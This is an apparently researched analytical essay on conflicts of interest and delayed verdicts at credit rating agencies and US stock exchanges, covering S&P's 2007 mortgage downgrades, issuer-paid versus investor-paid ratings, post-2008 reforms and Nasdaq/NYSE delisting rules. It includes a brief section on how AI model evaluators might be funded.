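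Only part of the 357 days should be counted as self-serving delay. House prices and borrowers' finances worsened during 2007, so many downgrades that were right in January 2008 might not have been justified a year earlier. The 153 days between the February recommendation and the July announcement are a fairer estimate, at least for the weakest tranches, because S&P's own specialists had already weighed the evidence on those and asked for public warnings.

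### What the agencies admitted

The Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013, alleging that from 2004 to 2007 the agency "limited, adjusted and delayed" updates to its criteria and models for fear of losing business (Justice Department, *Department of Justice Sues Standard & Poor's for Fraud in Rating Mortgage-Backed Securities*). That July a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case (Orrick, *California Federal District Court Allows Government's FIRREA-Based RMBS Suit to Proceed*, 2013).

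S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, split evenly between the federal government and a group of 19 states and the District of Columbia. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, S&P and its parent company acknowledged the statement of facts, including the slowed CDO model, the rejected February recommendation and the unadjusted CDO ratings. PBS reported that they did not have to admit wrongdoing. S&P also withdrew its allegation that the government had sued in retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of the United States.

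Moody's settled in January 2017 for nearly $864 million. The main admissions the Justice Department listed were about leniency and secrecy rather than lateness. Moody's acknowledged that from 2004 it rated certain Aaa (top-grade) CDO securities by a looser standard than the one it had published, and that it never announced the change to the general market. It also acknowledged leaving its managing directors to resolve the conflict between rating quality and winning business. Moody's (2017) stressed that the agreement contained no finding that it had broken the law.

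The documentary evidence that commercial pressure delayed verdicts is therefore much stronger for S&P than for Moody's. Neither company gave the subcommittee meaningful records from the time explaining how it decided on the July downgrades, and Moody's chief executive said he could not recall any aspect of the decision.

### The agencies' defence

Standard & Poor's (2013) argued that almost nobody foresaw how far the housing market would fall. Government officials were saying in 2007 that the subprime problem appeared contained, and another agency had independently given the same rating to every CDO the Justice Department cited. S&P also pointed out that it had downgraded a record 400 mortgage ratings in 2006 and had taken 637 negative actions between February and July 2007 on subprime securities issued in 2006.

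Some of this is persuasive. The Federal Reserve and the bank regulators earned no rating fees, yet they also failed to predict the collapse. Richard Gugliada, a former head of S&P's CDO group, told the subcommittee that the model's figure for the tendency of mortgage securities to default together was 40 out of 100, when 80 or 90 would have been closer to the truth. A mistake like that can make an AAA rating wrong without anyone delaying a downgrade. As in the plant-closure model, honest uncertainty may account for much of the total wait.

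But the defence explains the original grades better than it explains the delay in changing them. The warnings of November 2006 and February 2007 were about loans that borrowers had already stopped repaying, so acting on them did not require forecasting a national crash. The matching grades from other agencies are weak support for the defence, because the same banks were paying those agencies.

The agencies also had a case for keeping ratings stable. A downgrade can force investors to sell, so an agency that changed its grades with every monthly report could cause needless losses. In June 2005 the head of S&P's CDO group doubted that re-rating every old deal would be "the responsible thing to do to the market". That concern is a reason to ignore brief fluctuations, but overdue loans in these pools were rising month after month. It also can't justify giving new CDOs high grades based on old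 grades that the agency expected to cut. And by waiting, the agencies made the eventual shock larger, because they downgraded hundreds of securities within days.

S&P's lawyer, Floyd Abrams, defended the ratings as sincere opinions. "The ratings that were issued were believed by the people who issued them," he said (Insurance Journal, 2013). The case was settled, so no trial tested this claim. Some internal messages are evidence against it, including one from February 2007 in which Warner wrote that a colleague thought the mortgage ratings would not hold through the year. But investigators naturally published the most damaging messages, and not all of these undermine Abrams's defence. In July 2007 Ian Bell, who ran S&P's structured finance ratings in Europe, wrote to colleagues that he had never seen a more ethical organisation and that greed played very little part in its motives. He thought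 that if the company failed, the cause would be arrogance.

Ratings can also be biased when the analysts are sincere. Most of S&P's analysts may have believed the ratings they voted for, but managers chose the model, the number of surveillance staff and the members of the committee that heard the February warning. These choices affected how soon analysts would have reason to stop believing a rating.

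## Whether changing who pays makes ratings faster

If fees from bond issuers slowed the downgrades of 2007, an agency with another source of income should downgrade sooner. Egan-Jones Ratings and Rapid Ratings sell their ratings to investors, as the larger agencies did before 1970, and researchers have compared them with the agencies that issuers pay. Egan-Jones was usually faster until about 2002. Since then the evidence has been mixed, and some of it favours S&P.

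### When S&P began charging issuers

The closest thing to an experiment comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P did so in July 1974, so for four years two similar agencies graded the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their grades for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher grades until S&P switched, after which S&P's grades rose to match.

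The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. It cut an issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

Because Moody's is the comparison, a change that affected both agencies equally can't explain the result. But the effect is small, and it concerns a bond's initial grade, not how quickly an agency revises it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) draws a more favourable conclusion from the same period. It reports that after agencies started charging issuers, they predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to agencies that investors still paid, and it treats the higher grades as better informed. The two findings are partly compatible, since an agency can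 grade a bond slightly generously at issue and still react quickly to bad news.

### How many months ahead

In 2003 Richard Johnson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City studied companies near the line between investment grade and the riskier "speculative" grades. When S&P changed a company's grade, the new grade tended to match the one Egan-Jones had given at least ten weeks earlier. S&P's large downgrades seemed to follow a steady build-up of bad news that Egan-Jones had already taken into account.

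Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, a web page of research that favours the company, also cites leads of "up to 237 days" over Moody's and S&P, a figure it credits to William Beaver, Catherine Shakespeare and Mark Soliman. This is a maximum quoted by a firm that sells the ratings, so it is weak evidence of the usual lead. LaPlante (2005), who interviewed two of the researchers, reported that in their work Egan-Jones was well ahead of Moody's on good news, but Moody's was better at reflecting bad news and predicting default.

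Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, read the 2006 version of the Beaver study as showing that Egan-Jones led on downgrades too. They extended the comparison to the end of 2007 and added Fitch, the third large issuer-paid agency. They tested whether one agency's past actions helped predict another's later ones. Up to mid-2002, Egan-Jones's downgrades predicted those of the issuer-paid agencies, but not the reverse. After that, each side's downgrades predicted the other's. A downgrade by Egan-Jones made one by the issuer-paid agencies more likely for up to six months, while the reverse effect lasted up to four. These periods measure how long the effect lasted, not the average lead, so Egan-Jones was not necessarily two months faster.

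Nobody had changed who paid the large agencies. Berwart and colleagues attribute the improvement to political pressure from hearings held after Enron by Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which threatened the agencies' dominance. They also cite a 2009 study by Cheng and Neamtiu that found the three large agencies downgraded defaulting bonds earlier after 2002. Embarrassment over Enron could have had the same effect without any hearings. Both studies concern corporate bonds. S&P's slow mortgage downgrades came several years after this improvement, so an agency can speed up in one market and remain slow in another.

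In a more recent study, an issuer-paid agency was faster. Huang and Wang (2025), in *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud*, examined 177 accounting frauds between 1999 and 2018 at companies that both S&P and Egan-Jones rated. On average, S&P, the issuer-paid agency, took its first negative action 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones did. Huang and Wang attribute this lead to access, because companies that pay for a rating show the agency budgets, forecasts and loan agreements under a confidentiality agreement, and their executives meet its analysts in person.

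That access should help most with fraud, because the public accounts are false. A standard fraud-prediction model classified 54% of companies correctly, and adding S&P's negative actions improved this by only 2.5%. But Egan-Jones's actions added even less, and they slightly increased the number of frauds the model missed.

### The price in false warnings

An agency that downgraded a company at every bad sign would act before almost every default, but it would also frighten investors away from many sound borrowers. Investors who must sell a bond when it loses its investment grade prefer grades that rarely change. Egan-Jones's grades moved more than Moody's and dropped below investment grade more often. Soliman told LaPlante that Moody's had given many companies a chance to "ride it out", and that an early downgrade could push a struggling company into bankruptcy.

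Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with issuer-paid agencies on both accuracy and stability. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. As Klement describes the results, S&P's grades caught more defaults than Egan-Jones's at the same rate of false alarms, over both one and three years. Since S&P and Fitch both charge issuers, differences in staff, methods or access must matter a good deal.

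But a preference for stability does not explain all of the slowness. In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings. Moody's grades were steadier but slower to reflect default risk, even after allowing for Moody's reluctance to change ratings often. Rapid Ratings also ranked borrowers by risk more accurately, so it did not trade overall accuracy for speed, as Egan-Jones appears to have done relative to S&P. Each study covers only one or two investor-paid agencies, so it is hard to separate the effect of the payment model from the quality of a particular firm.

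Official status is one alternative explanation for the difference in speed. US regulators relied on the grades of certified agencies, which gave those agencies a reason to avoid sudden changes, and Egan-Jones was not certified until December 2007. *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?* (Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2016) compares ratings from before and after that date. Egan-Jones was timelier than a certified issuer-paid agency in both periods, so certification does not account for the difference.

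The large agencies can also warn investors early, without changing a grade, by revising a company's "outlook" or putting it on a watch list, as S&P did with a few mortgage securities in February 2007. This lets investors act on the warning unless they need stability and prefer to wait for the grade to change. Berwart and colleagues found that issuer-paid agencies were less cautious about these warnings than about grades, and that changes in their outlooks helped predict Egan-Jones's later grade changes.

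### A rival that issuers don't pay

Egan-Jones may have done more good as a check on S&P than as a replacement for it. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk after the coverage began. Markets also reacted more strongly when S&P changed a rating, according to a CFA Institute summary of the study. S&P presumably did not want a competitor to show that its ratings were slow.

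However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, and it may have chosen companies with more news coming out. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate grades. S&P's ratings could also have improved partly because companies were hiding less, which would still be a benefit of having the rival.

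The arrival of another issuer-paid agency seems to have had the opposite effect. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to measure how competition affected Moody's and S&P. Where Fitch's share grew more, their ratings rose and became less closely related to bond yields.

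The grades also became worse at predicting default. In industries where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the incentive to protect a good reputation by reducing the future profits it could earn.

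Fitch might have grown where defaults were harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this by using company accounts to predict defaults, and found that the accounts worked no worse in those industries. They also repeated part of the analysis using growth predicted from Fitch's 1995 market shares, which later events could not have influenced. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question with the same measure of competition and further controls, so the size of the effect remains open to dispute. Becker and Milbourn's study does not directly address delay, but together with Xia's result it suggests that a new agency is more useful if it can embarrass the established ones than if it competes for their customers.

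Investors have biases too. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for misstatements in its application for certification. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), Egan-Jones claimed not to know whether its subscribers would gain or lose if particular securities fell, although its staff knew some clients' positions. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suits investors who want the extra income and need a good rating to satisfy their regulators.

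Rating agencies also find it hard to support themselves on investors' fees. Once an agency tells its subscribers about a downgrade, the news spreads and other investors use it without paying. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, models competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies and finds that investor-paid ratings are more accurate but never take over the market, partly because of this free-riding.

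### What the reforms changed

None of the reforms after 2008 ended issuer-pays. Lawmakers tried instead to limit the influence of issuers' money. Bush reports in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that three US companies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, still accounted for about 95% of the world's outstanding bond ratings in 2019.

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, made it easier to sue a rating agency. Investors now had to show only that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly, not that it knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, studied corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012 and found that ratings became harsher but not more informative.

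The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the Act, other things being equal. If 20% of bonds had received one before the Act, about 32% would have received one afterwards. Dimitrov and colleagues count a speculative grade as a false warning if the bond does not default within a year. This measure is crude, because a speculative grade does not predict default within a year. Their evidence from prices is more convincing. A downgrade lowered a bond's price by about 1.02% on average before the Act and by 0.65% afterwards, which suggests that investors took downgrades less seriously.

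The law punishes an agency for missing a default but not for an unnecessary warning. In the two-threshold model, it can make silence so risky for the agency that it acts before society would want it to. This excess caution also does harm. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings then borrowed and invested less than similar unrated companies.

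Other researchers have judged the Act more favourably. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, found that rating changes became more informative after it, except for complex assets. Huang and Wang found that S&P became better at detecting fraud after 2008, while Egan-Jones, which had never depended on issuers for income, did not. Liability may therefore have made S&P more attentive to fraud. But an agency that lowers all its grades will also appear to warn earlier, even if its judgement has not improved, so none of these studies proves that liability made ratings faster.

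Another part of the Act made agencies liable as experts when an issuer's official filings quoted their ratings. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote them. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those products.

**Assigning agencies to deals.** Congress also told the SEC to create a system for choosing which agency gives a structured product, such as a mortgage security, its first grade. An issuer could then no longer reward a lenient agency with its next deal. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a December 2012 report to Congress on the idea, but Bush notes that the SEC never put such a system in place. There are therefore no results to assess. The plan covered first grades, so it would have affected late downgrades only indirectly, by making an agency less afraid of losing future business.

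The European Union requires issuers of some structured products to change agencies after a fixed period, and requires two ratings for structured products. Bush considers these rules more effective than the American ones and would extend rotation to all structured products, but bases this on legal analysis, not on measurements of delay. Rotation has one advantage for timing, since a new agency has no earlier grade of its own to defend. Requiring a second rating is riskier if the issuer picks and pays both agencies, because it then adds to the competition that Becker and Milbourn found harmful.

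The large agencies had policies separating sales from rating before the crisis, but Bush describes SEC examinations in 2008 which found that some agencies still let people involved in ratings join fee discussions. Stricter rules did not end the problem quickly. Carrier Management (2013) reported that SEC examiners had found four smaller agencies that did not separate analysis from business. The examiners also found that all the large agencies and six smaller ones had kept inadequate records of their rating actions. Poor records make it harder to catch a late downgrade, even at an agency that has separated the two jobs.

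**Reviewing a departed analyst's work.** When an analyst leaves to work for an issuer, US law requires the rating agency to review the analyst's recent ratings of that issuer and correct any that the conflict of interest influenced. This could catch an analyst who was lenient in the hope of a job. It would not have caught S&P's delays in 2007, which served S&P's own revenue. The review also starts only after the analyst has left.

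**Sharing data.** US rules require sellers of structured products to offer other certified agencies the same data they give the agency they hire, so that those agencies can publish grades nobody has paid them for. Huang and Wang suggest also giving investor-paid agencies more access to companies' private information, which would combine independence with S&P's main advantage. The weakness is that agencies would still need money to pay analysts to read the data.

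A change in rating agencies' access to company information may have slowed their verdicts. Until 2010, the agencies were exempt from a US rule that bars companies from giving material news to selected outsiders first. After the SEC removed the exemption, downgrades became more likely to follow a company's earnings announcement, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017). One would expect this if analysts had begun to wait for public figures. But the agencies argue that they can still get private information in much the same way.

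Regulators are better placed than academics to settle such questions because they can read the agencies' files. In a review published in May 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used rating files and internal procedures from a sample of agencies to examine how they monitor their existing ratings (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes results of CRA multi-firm review*, 2026).

### What this implies for paying AI evaluators

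The evidence gives some support to the idea that AI developers should not pay the people who judge their models. Experience in the 1970s suggests that payment can bias a verdict even between otherwise similar firms. But independent funding doesn't necessarily make an evaluator faster. A publicly funded evaluator that can test only released products might reach its verdict later than one that a developer pays and lets test its unreleased models, much as Egan-Jones was later than S&P in cases of fraud. Independent funding therefore needs to come with a right of access to unreleased models.

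The number of evaluators matters less than how they earn their money. If developers could choose among several, the evaluators might compete by being lenient, as the older rating agencies seem to have done when Fitch grew. Adding an evaluator that is funded differently and free to publish could put pressure on all of them, but it is less obvious who would fund it. Bond investors buy ratings because they lose money when a borrower defaults, but most of the people an AI disaster would harm are not choosing which model to buy. Outside AI auditors would therefore need another source of money, such as a levy that developers pay and an independent body distributes.

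The comparison with credit ratings is limited because an AI evaluator's accuracy is harder to check. Qin and Zhou could calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates for S&P and Egan-Jones because defaults are common enough to count. If an AI evaluator warns that a model is dangerous and the developer adds safeguards, the absence of a disaster could mean that the safeguards worked or that the warning was wrong.

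An evaluator's reputation would therefore be a weak guarantee. Becker and Milbourn point out that reputations form slowly even in the bond market, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they fall due. An AI evaluator might never face a comparable test. A supervisor could create an artificial test by giving evaluators models whose abilities it already knew, some above a threshold and some below. It could then record how long each evaluator took to reach a verdict and how often it was wrong, including how often it gave false warnings. The test would cover only dangers the supervisor already knew how to detect.

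## Stock exchanges that police their own customers

A US stock exchange earns fees from the companies whose shares it lists and from trading in those shares. It also decides when a listed company no longer meets its standards and when a broker deserves punishment. A prompt verdict in either case can cost it revenue. Rating agencies face a similar conflict, but an exchange's rules are binding, and the SEC has direct power over those rules.

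### A business with a regulator's duties

For most of their history, the exchanges belonged to brokers. Twenty-four brokers began organised trading in New York in 1792, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) remained a non-profit with brokers as its members until 2006. Nasdaq began in 1971 as a price-quotation system of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a self-regulatory organisation of brokers. NASD spun it off as a company in 2000. Both exchanges now belong to publicly traded companies. The NYSE's parent company warned its investors that the goal of maximising shareholder value "might contradict the exchanges' regulatory and self-regulatory responsibilities" (quoted in Min and Jin, 2021, *Relational Enforcement of Stock Exchange Rules*).

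Before it registers an exchange, the SEC must find that the exchange can enforce the securities laws and its own rules on its members. A registered exchange submits its rule changes to the SEC for approval, and since 1975 the SEC has also been able to add, amend or delete rules itself. The SEC can censure or suspend an exchange that fails to enforce the rules on its members, or cancel its registration.

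These powers are better suited to catching a hasty delisting than a delayed one. A company that loses its listing can appeal to the SEC, though it rarely wins, because the SEC checks only whether the facts were right and whether the exchange applied its own rules in line with the law. An investor who thinks the exchange should have acted months earlier has no such appeal, and courts generally don't let investors sue over breaches of exchange rules. Min and Jin add that the law on punishing exchanges mentions failures to enforce rules on members but not on listed companies, so the SEC's power over a lenient delisting policy may be weaker.

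An exchange also has fewer ways to punish a listed company than to punish a broker. It can fine, censure, suspend or expel a broker, or impose any other fitting sanction. It can send a listed company a public letter of reprimand or delist it, but it has few options in between. Min and Jin argue that this gap pushes exchanges towards leniency, because delisting is far too harsh for a minor breach.

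### What a removal costs, and who pays

In *Down and Out in the Stock Market*, Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio (2008) studied companies that the NYSE removed in 2002. In a 2004 draft, they followed 55 of these companies to the Pink Sheets, a trading system with no listing standards. On their first day there, the nine largest had an average trading volume of almost 11 million shares. By removing the companies, the NYSE gave up this trading and their listing fees.

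The share counts overstate the loss because most of the shares were worth pennies. The median company's first-day trading came to only $11,000. The NYSE's cost of acting, b in the two-threshold model, was probably substantial for a few well-known companies, such as Enron, and very small for most others.

Current shareholders lose far more. The average share price in the sample fell from 95 cents on the last day at the NYSE to 48 cents on the first day at the Pink Sheets. The average gap between the buying and selling price, a cost to anyone who trades, rose from about 6% of the share price to 17%. Some of the fall in price may have happened because investors took the removal as a bad sign for the company, not because the shares lost a good market. Even so, an exchange that delays a removal may be protecting shareholders as well as itself.

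Delay hurts the people who buy the shares while the company still has the exchange's approval. In early April 2020 investors learned that Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain listed on Nasdaq, had invented about $310 million of sales. Nasdaq halted trading within days and asked the company for information. On May 19, about six weeks later, it began removing the company from the exchange. The halt was a provisional measure that stopped people from buying the shares on Nasdaq while it waited for answers. It also stopped shareholders from selling there, and the price collapsed when trading resumed.

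### Grace periods and hearings

An exchange rarely removes a company as soon as it crosses a threshold. It usually allows a cure period, a fixed time in which the company can meet the standard again. Nasdaq (2026) justifies these periods as time to recover from temporary business problems or market conditions. The procedure for low share prices appears in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2025):

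1. The closing bid price, the most that buyers are offering at the end of the day, stays below $1 for 30 consecutive business days.
2. Nasdaq notifies the company, which has 180 days to get the price back to $1 for at least ten business days in a row.
3. A company that meets certain other standards may have a second 180 days.
4. Nasdaq's staff issue a decision to remove the company, which can ask for a hearing. The shares normally keep trading until the hearing panel decides, unless the company has already had the second 180 days.
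5. The panel can allow up to 180 more days, counted from the staff's decision.

A company can therefore trade below $1 for about 13 months before anyone holds a hearing. The NYSE gives companies six months to fix a low share price, and 18 months to fix many other failures once it has accepted their recovery plan.

Extensions can add up even when the breach is beyond dispute. Nasdaq sent USA Technologies, a company listed on the exchange, a first notice on October 2, 2018 for failing to file its annual report. It accepted the company's plan and gave it until March 2019. In February, Nasdaq staff concluded that the company would miss that date and began the process of removing it from the exchange. The company appealed, and a panel gave it until September 9. It missed that deadline too, appealed again and lost. Nasdaq removed it on February 4, 2020, 490 days after the first notice. For much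 of that time, investors traded the shares without up-to-date accounts.

To see how typical this was, Min and Jin collected every disclosure that companies made in 2019 about breaches of listing standards. Exchanges sent 409 notices of a breach and began 117 removals. Of those 117 companies, 41 were still listed when Min and Jin checked. Only about a quarter of companies that receive a notice seem to reach the removal stage, but this is an estimate because some of the 2019 removals followed notices from earlier years.

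Almost three-quarters of the notices and removals concerned numerical standards, such as the $1 minimum, which anyone can check against market data. Another 61 concerned corporate governance, such as the independence of directors. Companies had reported 37 of those breaches themselves, and just one led to the start of a removal. Exchanges seem to enforce numerical standards more readily than standards that need judgement, which is discouraging for AI safety because most capability thresholds are in words.

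Min and Jin think that lenient enforcement does not lead to widespread cheating. They checked the boards of companies in the S&P 1500, an index that covers about 90% of the US stock market by value, and found no breach of the rule that most directors must be independent. Their explanation is that the exchange and the company expect to deal with each other for years, so the company obeys the rules and reports its own lapses so that the exchange will be patient if the company later gets into serious trouble. The lack of private lawsuits helps, because admitting a lapse to the exchange does not expose the company to claims from investors.

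This argument gives a decider a respectable reason to be patient, since companies may report fewer problems to an exchange that removes them at the first lapse. But the evidence comes from large companies and a rule that was easy to meet, because many boards already had a big majority of independent directors before it existed. A company whose shares have fallen to 40 cents can't fix that by cooperating, and patience may then only keep new buyers exposed for longer.

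### Forty companies below a dollar

In 2002 a company breached the NYSE's price rule when its shares' average closing price over 30 trading days fell below $1. It then had six months to recover. Low prices were among the reasons the NYSE removed 40 of the companies in the sample, and Macey and colleagues counted how long each had been in breach before its removal. Mutual Risk Management had been in breach for one trading day, Bethlehem Steel for 154, and Asia Pacific Wire & Cable for 200. Five companies had not yet breached the rule. The median for the other 35 was 35 trading days, or seven weeks.

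Macey and colleagues conclude that the NYSE applied its rules too arbitrarily, but their figures are better evidence of inconsistency than of lateness. Only three of the 40 companies were in breach for more than six months (about 126 trading days). Most left the exchange well before a full cure period would have ended, often because they had also gone bankrupt or fallen below the minimum market value.

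The figures don't show that money drove the timing either. An exchange trying to protect its trading revenue should have kept the largest companies longest, but the largest were in breach for an average of 49 trading days and the smallest for 58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison covers so few companies that it could have missed a real effect. The sample also contains only companies that the NYSE removed, so it leaves out any that stayed in breach and kept their listing.

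The delays after bankruptcy were longer. The NYSE removed Global Crossing the day after it filed for bankruptcy and Enron after 30 trading days, but Owens Corning kept trading for more than two years. The average for the 20 companies removed on this ground was 131 trading days, although four of them never went bankrupt. Under the written rule, as Macey and colleagues describe it, the NYSE "may consider" removing a company that files for bankruptcy. The rule apparently set no deadline, and some of the longest waits in the study occurred under it.

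One of their proposals was to let a company that fails the standards keep trading with an X added to its ticker symbol, the short code that identifies a share. The exchange could then announce that the company was below standard without ending trading, so both the exchange and the shareholders would lose less from a prompt announcement. S&P's public watch list served a similar purpose for bonds, although S&P was slow to use it in 2007.

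Macey and colleagues also asked whether exchanges should make removal decisions at all. Britain and Germany had already moved that power to a regulator, partly because a profit-seeking exchange might not weigh the interests of the whole market. Hong Kong had considered the question and left the power with its exchange. In the published version of the study, they write that the removal process needs to change as exchanges become profit-seeking.

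### Replacing judgement with a clock

US exchanges kept the power to remove companies, but in 2025 and 2026 they proposed rules that would take away much of their discretion over the cheapest shares. Some of the old standards were very loose. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), NYSE American, the NYSE's sister exchange, would "consider" removing a company whose shares had sold at a low price "for a substantial period of time" and which had not acted to raise it. The new rules set specific prices and numbers of days instead.

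| Rule | What triggers removal | Cure period | Trading during an appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, $1 | Bid price below $1 for 30 business days | 180 days, sometimes 360 | Usually, but not after a second 180 days | In force |
| Nasdaq, 10 cents | Bid price of 10 cents or less for 10 business days | None | No | In force since January 19, 2026 |
| Nasdaq, $5 million | Listed shares worth less than $5 million for 30 business days | None | No | Approved July 22, 2026; on hold from July 29 |
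| NYSE and NYSE American, 25 cents | One closing price below 25 cents | None | No | Approved August 14, 2026; NYSE American's version starts July 1, 2027 |

Nasdaq's earlier 10-cent rule covered only companies in a cure period, which could not begin until the share price had been below $1 for 30 business days. A share that fell overnight from $2 to 5 cents could therefore trade for about 40 business days before Nasdaq's staff had to act, and longer if the company requested a hearing. Under the new rule, which Robinson+Cole's *Nasdaq Implements Accelerated Delisting for Securities Trading Below $0.10 for Ten Consecutive* dates to January 2026, Nasdaq suspends a share after ten consecutive business days below 10 cents, even if the company requests a hearing.

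Nasdaq told the SEC that companies in this position are usually in deep distress, are unlikely to recover, and often face removal on other grounds. In other words, it no longer expected to learn much by waiting. The SEC received no comments on the proposal and approved it 105 days after Nasdaq filed it.

A company can get around a threshold based on share price with a reverse split, for example by swapping ten old shares for one new one, which raises the price without making the company more valuable. Nortel, a telecoms manufacturer, announced one in 2003 specifically to avoid losing its listing. Macey and colleagues had called the $1 rule "particularly pointless" because it ignores a company's total market value. Nasdaq's newer $5 million rule uses that total (the price multiplied by the number of listed shares), which a reverse split does not directly change.

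Under the rule the SEC approved, a company below $5 million in market value for 30 business days would leave the exchange immediately. A hearing panel could let it return, but unless the staff had made an error, the company would have to meet the tougher standards for a new listing within 180 days, according to Manatt's *SEC Approves Nasdaq's New $5 Million MVLS Continued Listing Standard*. Nasdaq had first wanted the panel to overturn a removal only if the staff had made an arithmetic mistake.

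The rule lasted a week. The Small Public Company Coalition, which says it represents affected companies, and a company called Cemtrex gave notice that they would ask the full Commission to review the approval, according to Goodwin's *SEC Stay Puts Nasdaq’s New $5 Million MVLS Listing Standard on Hold* (2026). SEC staff had granted that approval on the Commission's behalf. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Nasdaq’s $5 Million MVLS Rule Automatically Stayed After Petitions for SEC Review* (2026) stresses that the notices suspended the rule automatically, without a decision by the commissioners. By early August, the commissioners had not ruled on its merits. The default during a delay again shaped the outcome, this time at a higher level, because the companies keep their old grace periods until the SEC finishes its review.

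*NYSE Rule Amendments Revise Stock Price Continued Listing Criteria* (2026) describes the NYSE's earlier practice of acting promptly when a share fell below 10 cents, even during a cure period. A new rule formalizes this practice and raises the price to 25 cents. A single close below that price means immediate suspension, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Approves NYSE and NYSE American $0.25 Minimum Trading Price Continued Listing*. Of the new rules, this one acts fastest and is the most likely to remove a company after one unusually bad day. Manatt's *SEC Approves NYSE American $0.25 Minimum Trading Price Rule* reports that NYSE American postponed its version by nine months, which gives companies time to prepare.

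These rules are quick because they end the cure period and also have the exchange suspend a company's shares during an appeal, instead of letting them trade until a panel decides. A company whose shares are still trading gains from every week the hearing is delayed, so suspending them first gives it a reason to want a fast hearing.

The exchanges proposed these rules themselves, which is some evidence that they don't always prefer delay. But the rules apply where an exchange has the least to lose. A company whose shares trade at 5 cents generates little revenue and can embarrass the exchange that lists it, while one at 60 cents can still trade for more than a year. The deadlines also depend on the share price, which the market publishes every day. AI developers have no equivalent figure, so someone would first have to run a test.

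### Competition, and the companies Nasdaq let in

A listed company that dislikes one exchange's rules can move to another. The NYSE used to refuse companies that gave some shares more votes than others, but it dropped that rule after General Motors and Dow Jones threatened to leave for Nasdaq, as Macey and colleagues recount. Newer exchanges also compete on rules. Advisor Perspectives' *Texas Stock Exchange Sets IPO Rules to Challenge NYSE and Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the Texas exchange plans to give companies more freedom to create shares with extra votes and to pay for acquisitions in stock. Both examples show how a body may loosen its standards when its customers can leave, though neither involves delay. Bond issuers had a similar choice between rating agencies when Fitch grew.

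But reputation also gives an exchange a reason to enforce its rules, because companies pay for a listing partly to show investors that they meet high standards. Min and Jin describe a disagreement about how much this helps. The legal scholar Marcel Kahan argued that an exchange would prefer the public to believe that nobody breaks its rules, and that catching offenders undermines that belief. Adam Pritchard, another legal scholar, replied that violations are hard to hide and that the SEC is watching. Min and Jin side mostly with Pritchard, because one large scandal can damage an exchange more than a hundred small breaches.

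A case from December 2026 gives Kahan's side some support. The SEC charged Nasdaq with failing to follow its own listing rule when it admitted very small companies that were selling shares to the public for the first time, and Nasdaq agreed to pay $8 million. Nasdaq had identified 55 applicants as having a "high" possibility of volatile trading soon after launch. It approved all 55 between January 2024 and December 2025, and 51 went on to sell shares, according to Tommy (2026), in *SEC Charges Nasdaq for Failure to Comply With Microcap IPO Listing Rules*. Some of the shares then traded erratically.

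The SEC said Nasdaq had information about "potentially concerning activity" by some brokers and about possible future manipulation, according to *Nasdaq to pay $8 mln to settle US SEC charges over microcap* (Prentice, Heavey and Jackson, 2026). Nasdaq admitted no wrongdoing. It described the case as a disagreement over how much discretion one of its rules allowed, and said the SEC had not established misconduct in connection with any of the companies.

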